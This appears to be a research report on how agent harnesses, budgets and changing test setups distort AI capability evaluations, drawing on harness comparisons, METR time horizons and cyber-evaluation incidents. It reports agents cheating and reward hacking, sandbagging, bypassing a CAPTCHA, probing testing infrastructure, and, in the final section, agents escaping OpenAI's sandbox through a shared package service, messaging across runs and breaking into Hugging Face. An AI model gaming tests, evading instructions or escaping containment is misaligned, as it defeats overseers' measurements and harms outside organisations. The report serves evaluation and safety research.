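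A change of harness can also reverse the order of two models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands, an open platform for agents, and 19 in PI, a lean harness with four tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could disappear in another run. But the gap between the two models changed by 24 tasks, or 38 percentage points, from one harness to the other, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

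GPT-6 Astra showed a gap of similar size on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 in the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent for $19,000 in its Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run so that the model can keep building on it.

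TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This suggests that the gain came mostly from access to earlier work and only a little from thinking longer about each move. In games solved in both harnesses, runs in the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

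Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scores tripled when OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. These are a developer's figures for its own model, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with them.

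Differences this large make comparisons between harnesses misleading. Much of the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol had played in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra still beat Sol by about 55 points in the same harness, but the other 37 points of the apparent improvement came from the change of harness.

### Comparisons that found small differences

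In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Qwen solved 48 per cent in Goose and 50 per cent in each of the other two. MiniMax solved 38 per cent in Goose and 46 per cent in each of the other two. MiniMax's 8-point gap, the larger of the two, had an interval from 0 to 18 points.

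The harnesses differed far more in the amount of text they processed. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many, and the ratio was much the same with MiniMax. The number of turns was similar, so the difference came from the amount of text per turn. Vats and Golev infer that the bill would also be about 40 times higher, but this is probably too high, because an agent resends most of its earlier text at every step and providers usually charge much less for text they have just processed. The harnesses also report their totals differently, and Goose gives no breakdown.

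*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measures how much a score changes when the same harness is run again, which none of these comparisons does. It tests seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeats runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median. Switching to another harness also changed 13 per cent, while switching to another model changed 26 per cent.

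They ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 tasks that they could score. In eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the 90 per cent interval excluded any difference larger than 5 points. The reruns were most clearly useful for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the first run, its scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that would have looked like a harness effect without the first run. When both runs were combined, no difference between harnesses was statistically significant.

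Liu and Han found two real exceptions, both involving OpenCode. It scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. With some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10 per cent more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

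*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 simulated work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating records. The gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points for nine of the models, and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. These gaps overstate the real differences between harnesses, because noise would separate the highest and lowest of seven scores even if the harnesses were equally good.

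Yao, Tan and colleagues therefore also tested whether the harness that works best for a model on some tasks also works best on others. They picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tried it on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of matching a harness to a model on one set of tasks thus disappears on the next.

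| Comparison | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Runs per task | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 5 models, 3 harnesses | 139 | 3 | 28 points (Opus 4.7); 23 points (Haiku 4.5) if lost attempts count as failures |
| Li and colleagues | 5 models, 4 harnesses, plus two vendors' own | 282 on three benchmarks | 1 | 27 points (Claude Opus 5) |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses | 50 | 1 | 8 points (MiniMax M2.5) |
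| Liu and Han | 7 models, 3 harnesses | 45 hard tasks; 445 more for four models | 1 to 3 | 14 points (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) |
| Yao, Tan and colleagues | 10 models, 7 harnesses | 274 | 1 | 39 points (Qwen3.8-27B); at most 9.5 for the others |

### Why the findings differ

How much the harness appears to affect a score depends partly on whether all the harnesses in a comparison are competent. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have blamed the harness. The experiments that found small differences mostly compared finished products that many programmers use every day. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared a harness built for repairing software with a general-purpose one, so a large gap is unsurprising.

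Even a mature harness can work well with one model and poorly with another. When Li and colleagues read matched transcripts, they found that models started nearly all repairs themselves, so success often depended on whether the harness showed the model that something had gone wrong. The OpenHands harness stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero.

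PI's shell sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its shell commands, which may be one reason it did so well in PI.

One task shows the effect. Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image, and in two harnesses, PI and openJiuwen, it wrote a script that left the image editor waiting for input forever. In PI, the run stayed frozen until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped waiting after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out that its script had no command to quit the editor, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes. It was partly lucky, because the frozen command had already saved the image.

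The poor result for OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B also seems to have a mundane cause. When a model's reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts it to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Reaching the limit ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase is consistent with this explanation but isn't statistically significant.

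The length of the task also matters. A small bug fix may fit in a single context window, while an agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game has to remember which rules it has already worked out. Cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent attempts a multi-step attack, also involve long tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, and concluded that leaving compaction out would understate what some models can do.

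Compaction doesn't explain every large gap, though. Kimi K3 did best in the openJiuwen harness, where compaction ran in only one of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. And although mini-SWE-agent can't condense a long history, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context window there mostly on tasks that it also failed in the other two harnesses.

Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and leading models of comparable ability, the harness often affects the score as much as the choice of model, or more. In the software repair reruns, a new model changed twice as many outcomes as a new harness, which suggests otherwise for that kind of task. Liu and Han also cite a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points when one model was run in five harnesses, and 16.8 points when twelve models were run in one harness. The benchmark result counts against treating the harness as the main cause of scores in general,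 but it doesn't refute the claim about comparable models, because the scores of twelve models will span more points if some of the models are weak.

A harness can also raise a score by getting the agent to do something its operator might not want. In one task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a check that websites use to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the check. Two of those runs ended there and scored zero. The third harness, openJiuwen, automatically sends the model a message to keep working when a run stops without a sign of completion. After two such messages, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the check, passed it and completed the task, receiving full marks. Li and colleagues point out that an operator may prefer the runs that scored zero.

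### Do better models need less help from a harness?

The gap between the best and worst harness shrank with more capable models on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones. Before running the experiment, Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness because they would plan and correct themselves. On the easier questions, the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder ones, it was 26, 22 and 28 points. These figures exclude the attempts lost to the software fault. If those count as failures, Sonnet rather than Opus has the smallest gap at both levels, so the prediction fails on the easier questions too.

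As Starace had expected, Yao, Tan and colleagues found that models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses. The rank correlation across their ten models was −0.76. But even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average, the share of tasks completed in full varied by 9 points between harnesses.

The scores from Li and colleagues suggest how both findings could be right. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst score across the four harnesses that ran every model. All five models scored above 50 per cent in every harness on TUA-Bench, which covers general command-line work and is much easier than Terminal-Bench 4.

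| Model | Gap on TUA-Bench | Gap on Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 points | 27 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 points | 11 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 points | 11 points |
| Kimi K3 | 14 points | 17 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 points | 6 points |

On the easier benchmark, the two strongest models' scores vary least between harnesses. On the harder one, Claude's scores vary most and DeepSeek's least, because DeepSeek solved no more than six tasks in any harness and its score had little room to vary. The choice of harness seems to matter most for tasks that a model can solve, but not reliably. The same reasoning explains why Claude Opus 5.5's scores differed so little between harnesses in the experiment with reruns. It solved over 93 per cent of the larger set of tasks in each harness, so even a perfect harness could have added only a few points.

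With one run per task, this result is only suggestive. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a model that reasons at length before acting may gain less from a harness that makes it plan. Even so, stronger models may still depend on the harness for harder tasks. Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities deliberately choose hard tasks, so they have little reason to expect the problem to go away.

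### What a larger budget adds

UK AISI increased the token budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million. According to OpenAI, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. The best result at 100 million tokens was therefore below the model's maximum, and nobody can tell from the figures where performance would level off.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues saw SWE-agent's successful runs finish early, and extra budget seemed unlikely to help. In the newer runs by Li and colleagues, however, solved tasks took more model calls than failed ones in 17 of 20 combinations on Terminal-Bench 4, where agents had up to eight hours. On ALE-CLI, a benchmark of professional work, this was true of only 1 combination in 21. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a budget large enough for one kind of task is large enough for another.

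To measure the effect of a budget, evaluators have to vary it within a single harness, because a harness that uses more resources can still do worse. GPT-6 Astra solved 60 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52 per cent in DeepSeek's harness at $19.94 per task. That is about $8 per solved task in PI and $38 in DeepSeek's harness. The pattern on GAIA was similar. On the harder questions, the ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6 to 9 for the planning harnesses. In attempts where a tool failed, the ReAct loop produced a correct answer 38 per cent of the time, and the planning harnesses did so 51 to 57 per cent of the time.

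### Lower bounds and ceilings

A score is usually a lower bound on what the model could do, because a failure is weaker evidence of what the model can't do than a success is of what it can. OpenAI recommends that evaluators explicitly call the score a lower bound when they have pushed elicitation as far as they can and performance is still improving.

Shortcuts are the main exception to treating a score as a lower bound, because they can push it above the model's real ability. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can be expected to complete at a given success rate, based on how long a person would need. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR disallowed successes that came from reward hacking.

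A claim that one model is better than another needs different evidence. OpenAI suggests testing both with the same tasks, scoring and budget, in one shared harness or a fixed set of them. METR does this with a small set of harnesses, and it measured models again when it changed its tasks and testing framework. Even a shared harness may suit one model better than the other, as the reversal between Claude and GPT on Terminal-Bench shows. Testing in several harnesses, with a rerun in each, would support a more general claim.

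A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound on the harm it could do, not a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors, or hidden ways in, that a model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators build a test task that resembles the dangerous behavior, get the best performance they can from the model, and extrapolate to the real deployment.

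To treat the score as an upper bound, evaluators must also argue that nobody will get more out of the model in use than they did in the test. For deliberate misuse, this means comparing the testers with the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try, and each of them is probably more skilled. But they cannot match the whole open-source community, which may later publish better harnesses that anyone can use.

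Any such bound can therefore become outdated. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have been a poor upper bound even on the day ARC Prize measured it. Redwood Research proposes that developers repeat their evaluations as harnesses improve and respond if the results start to show dangerous capabilities. This works while the model stays on the developer's own servers, but once others have a copy, the developer can't take it back if a new evaluation reveals a greater danger.

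The model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which is called sandbagging, and a better harness won't necessarily overcome this. Developers can train the model on similar dangerous tasks so that it learns to make a full effort, but they have few such tasks. If they train on five of ten tasks and test on the other five, the model might sandbag on only one of the test tasks, which the training didn't include.

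Redwood Research thought the models of its day could not sandbag so selectively. That judgement has to be rechecked for each new generation of models. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The result may therefore be weaker evidence of what the model would do when it doesn't suspect a test.

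An upper bound also applies only to the environment in which evaluators measured it, including its network access. Liu and Han began their experiment with internet access, and in 71 per cent of the early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. The agents then had to write the fix themselves, so their scores are not an upper bound on what they could achieve with an open network.

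## How narrow tests were widened, and what they then measured (2025 to mid-2026)

Liu and Han saw their agents downloading published fixes, so they closed the network and started again. Evaluators often have less time to start over. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes one to two weeks or more, even with the tasks already built. Building a new setup for every model would take much longer and make its score hard to compare with earlier ones, so evaluators tend to keep their existing setup and add to it. After several additions, an agent may be able to do far more than the builders planned, and its score may no longer measure what it was originally meant to measure.

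### Changes that look too small to review

A score can shift even when nobody means to change the test. In late 2024, public institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics problems on the same model, with the same kind of prompt, and got different results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that they traced the discrepancy to differences in how their programs extracted answers from the model's replies and in how many tokens they allowed. Larger changes to a test can also go without a new review, and evaluators rarely publish how they decide which changes need one.

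Each task added to an existing harness brings its own files and services, and the access that the harness gives the agent may have been safe only with those of the earlier tasks. Because the harness has already worked, a reviewer is likely to check only the new tasks themselves. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a Cybench challenge accidentally left in the task's configuration file.

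Evaluators usually add a tool to remove a particular obstacle and judge it by that purpose, as CAISI did when it gave agents internet access so they could install packages. In one cyber evaluation, AISI allowed internet access because a capable attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters to measure the underlying model. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but a reviewer who considers them separately may never think about an agent that has both internet access and no filters.

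Raising the budget adds no tools or permissions, but it gives rare behaviour more chances to occur. If an agent takes an out-of-scope action once in 10,000 steps on average, a run of 50 steps has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing one, and a run of 5,000 steps has a 39 per cent chance. If ten copies of an agent that evaluators have already accepted each run for 5,000 steps in parallel, the chance is over 99 per cent. These figures assume that the steps are independent. Agents that share their discoveries could do more, because each can use what the others find.

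When an outside partner supplies the environment, each organisation may assume that the other has checked the network, as happened to Anthropic and one of its partners in 2026.

Replacing the model with a stronger one leaves the tasks, tools and budget unchanged, so a reviewer who checks the setup for changes finds none. Even then, the world outside the setup changes. Competitors post solutions after a hacking contest ends, and programmers fix the bugs that software benchmarks use as tasks. Cursor, which sells a programming agent, describes a run in a software environment built after the fix for the bug came out. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, inferred that somebody had already solved it, and looked for the solution.

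The effects of these changes multiply. If four changes in a row each double the number of actions an agent can take, the final setup allows sixteen times as many as the original, though no reviewer approved more than a doubling. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare the new setup with the last one examined in full, rather than with last month's.

### The growth of Anthropic's cyber tests

Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the 40 challenges in Cybench. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company added benchmarks as new ones came out and as its models improved. For Mythos 5 in 2026, it included CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test whether a model can find new vulnerabilities. It also used an independent assessment and environments built by outside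 partners, who could offer more varied scenarios than Anthropic could build alone.

The new tests measured whether a model could find new vulnerabilities. Cybench's challenges come from contests for human hackers and have known solutions, so its score measures how many existing puzzles a model can solve. Finding a new vulnerability is closer to what a real attacker does. It is also the skill an agent would need to break out of its own sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A programme that switches to the new tests therefore needs stronger isolation, even if the tasks run on the same machines.

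Anthropic now considers a capable agent a substantial threat even in an environment without sensitive information, though it acknowledges that a network of fictional companies may seem low-risk. It ran the partners' challenges without the filters and monitoring that protect its public models, a practice it calls safe only if the environment is properly contained. The prompts told the model to find the hidden text but set no limits on where to look. That instruction does little harm in a sealed environment, but some environments from Irregular, one of the partners, had live internet access that neither company knew about. In three incidents in these environments, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

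The number of transcripts had also grown beyond what people could read. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 11,750 hours to read them all, or roughly six years of full-time work. At the same pace, reading ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 challenges would take about 33 hours. Anthropic concluded that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

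### Answers within the agent's reach

Some tests require an open network. In BrowseComp, a model must search the web for answers to questions, and it may also find pages that reveal the benchmark's answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 records two corrections to the model's BrowseComp scores after an improved detection program found unintended solutions.

With a single agent, the program flagged three cases that the earlier version had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. With several agents working together, the program flagged 11 cases. This time Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model got 8 right, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

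The two corrections are the same size only because Anthropic treated the flagged answers differently. Three wrong answers lowered the score by 0.24 points, so marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. The reruns suggest that the model could have found most of the answers legitimately, but they also gave it a second attempt at questions it might have failed the first time.

Software benchmarks can leak answers even without network access. A copy of a software project usually includes a record of its changes, which may contain the later fix. Hamin and Edelman note that users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching this record. In CAISI's transcripts, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. More recent agents still use such shortcuts. Cursor found one that copied a fix from the project's history and another that came across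 a web page with the hidden tests and the official solution.

Estimates of how much these leaks matter vary widely. Hamin and Edelman cite a test in which restricting access to a site that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15 per cent. In CAISI's transcripts, models succeeded by looking up solutions online in only 0.3 per cent of Cybench runs, and by looking up later code in 0.1 per cent of SWE-bench Verified runs. CAISI's figures are lower bounds, because the program that searched the transcripts may have missed cases. They also come mostly from models much weaker than those of 2026.

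The most common successful shortcut in CAISI's data was overwhelming a server in CVE-Bench, a test in which agents have to exploit a known software flaw. Agents are meant to show that they exploited the flaw by causing a particular effect on the server, such as making it stop responding. The scoring program checks for the effect but not how the agent caused it, so agents got credit for overwhelming the server in 4.8 per cent of runs. Several models, including the older GPT-4o, found loopholes in the same few tasks, so the problem probably lay more in the tasks than in any one model.

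Agents attempt shortcuts far more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in cyber tests, meaning it took a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, one of five models. The models searched for solutions online, attacked machines that weren't the target and probed the testing software for answers. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure.

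AISI used another model to find these attempts and treats its counts as lower bounds. For its published capability results, staff also read transcripts, and AISI believes that cheating has not inflated those results. When AISI asked the tested models about their behaviour, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Researchers disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how each developer trains its models. However, Hamin and Edelman cite an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible, so that a model could pass only by cheating. In that experiment, more capable models generally cheated more often.

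CAISI's Cybench results suggest one way to reconcile these findings. Every model tried to guess the hidden text on at least one challenge, but no guess worked. Only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding solutions online. Weak and strong models may therefore attempt shortcuts about equally often, with strong models choosing ones that work. If so, a setup that once produced accurate scores may produce inflated ones as models improve, even if nobody changes it.

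### How the treatment of cheating changes a time horizon

METR's time horizons are especially sensitive to such shortcuts. METR runs each model about six times on each task and fits a curve to find the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. Programs and people look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them.

An invented example shows how much those decisions matter. In it, a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. In 20 runs on eight-hour tasks, the model does the work properly 10 times, cheats 8 times and fails twice.

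If the reviewers count cheating as failure, the model has 10 successes and 10 failures on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are even, so its time horizon is eight hours. If they discard the 8 runs in which the model cheated, it has 10 successes and 2 failures, or odds of five to one. The odds become even when tasks are five times as long, so the time horizon is 40 hours. If they count cheating as success, it has 18 successes and 2 failures, so the odds are nine to one and the time horizon is 72 hours.

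When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the results had the same pattern but were even further apart.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 8 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 40 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 72 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

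METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting cheating as failure is a cautious way to estimate what the model has shown it can do, but it may underestimate what the model is capable of, because an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task without it.

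Disallowing reward hacking had only about halved the estimate for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI could still present the lower figure as a useful correction. Sol's highest estimate is more than 20 times its lowest. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. Sol used its intermediate submissions in one task to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

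METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, in addition to the model's own tendencies. An evaluator could therefore change the measured time horizon by rewriting a prompt, without giving the agent any new tool.

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It could no longer answer this with its own test, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

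### A harness that changed the question

Adding a harness can also change what a safety benchmark measures. Most safety benchmarks are single-turn, but customers now use models inside agents, so it makes sense to run the same questions through a harness too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with six leading models and four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The paper's first version, from March 2026, reported 62,808 evaluations, and the October version reports 60,112.

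The models answered each question directly and in three harnesses. Two of these, a ReAct loop and a multi-agent setup, each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points on average, which was within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends the parts to separate calls of the model, and merges the replies. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95 per cent interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

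Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split them among several calls, so the results may not show that dividing work makes a model less safe. Of 150 questions that Gringras traced, 75 had options when they entered the splitting step, but no worker position received options in more than five cases. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final step, which did have the options, had to turn their replies into a choice.

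Gringras recovered 40 to 89 per cent of the loss in safety scores by restoring the options, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an account of the first version. So most of the apparent harm came from changing the question, though some may have had other causes.

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised safety scores by 19.6 points for sycophancy and 4.8 points for bias, but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open ones, so these gaps reflect the scoring method as well as the format and don't show that a model became safer without the options.

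The averages also hide opposite effects on individual models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so testing only one of them would mislead an evaluator about the other. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software, which might have favoured it, but the main map-reduce result holds when that model is excluded. The benchmarks cover fairly mild problems, so the experiment can't show whether harnesses distort tests of more dangerous behaviour in the same way.

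### Time Horizon 1.1

Publishing what changed in a test can prevent some of these misunderstandings. In January 2026, METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its test. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It mostly revised or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. METR also moved from Vivaria, the testing software it had built in 2023, to UK AISI's Inspect.

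METR changed the tasks and the software together, so it ran three models on both sets of tasks in both programs to tell which change had affected the scores. The estimates below are time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

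For o3, the new tasks raised the estimate in both Vivaria and Inspect, while the move to Inspect lowered it on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. The intervals are wide. For example, o3's estimate of 94 minutes has a range of 49 to 171. But when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR thinks these two models performed slightly better in Vivaria because of its harness, including its prompts.

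METR remeasured 14 of the 33 earlier models. Some of the others were no longer available, some were too old to work with the new harness without major changes, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. In March 2026, it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so later estimates differ somewhat from these.

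Because scores mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR suspects the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection rules. Someone who combined old scores for early models with new scores for recent ones could have mistaken part of this change for a real acceleration.

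The new version also has 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, which made the estimates for the best models less uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest. Five months later, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made the results of several long tasks unusable, which removed much of the benefit.

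METR's comparison of the two programs covers only scores. A move to new testing software can also change which files and machines an agent can reach, and similar scores wouldn't reveal this. An evaluator would also have to compare the access rules to know whether such a move had widened the permitted scope.

METR widened its test again in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended work. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. A task like this has no automatic scoring program for an agent to exploit, but people have to read and judge every submission.

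## The ExploitGym runs at OpenAI (May to July 2026)

The shortcuts described so far mostly distorted scores, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI looking for a shortcut attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the cyber skills of two models with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to attack a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some of the agents got out of OpenAI's isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

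OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside account of what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with its cyber filters off. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal model.

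### What OpenAI intended and what the setup permitted

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in its own container, on one security task. The setup permitted much more.

| Part of the setup | What OpenAI intended | What the setup permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of runs | Each agent works alone | Agents could leave messages for one another in a package service they all used |
| Network | No internet access; software packages come from an internal service | The internal service had its own internet connection, which agents found ways to use |
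| Login for the package service | Agents install packages | Until early July, many runs had the same login and could use it to write files as well |
| Budget | Enough reasoning to show a model's best performance | Days of work, some of it with far more reasoning than OpenAI's products offer |
| Safeguards | Off, so that refusals and filters don't hide ability | No production filter or reviewing model checked an agent's actions |

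OpenAI had introduced the package service partly as a precaution, so that containers could install software without contacting public websites. The containers fetched packages from OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package manager, which needed an internet connection to download them. In an early disclosure, OpenAI (2026) stated that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access. This was true of each container, but the containers could connect to Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

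Artifactory also connected the containers to one another. Two runs with no direct link can still communicate if one can write to a place that the other can read. According to Wijk and colleagues, Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see that others were fetching packages at the same time.

The two paths differ in how easily an evaluator could have foreseen them. Agents built their first message board in May with the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw, so communication between runs was already within the permitted scope. To reach the internet, they had to exploit flaws in Artifactory, some of them previously unknown. Internet access is therefore closer to what Apollo Research calls a reachable capability, because it depended on the model's skill as well as on the setup. Still, even without knowing about any particular flaw,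 an evaluator could have noticed that Artifactory was online and that many runs shared it.

This gap remained even though OpenAI told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that any other approach would fail the task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it.

### How separate runs pooled their effort

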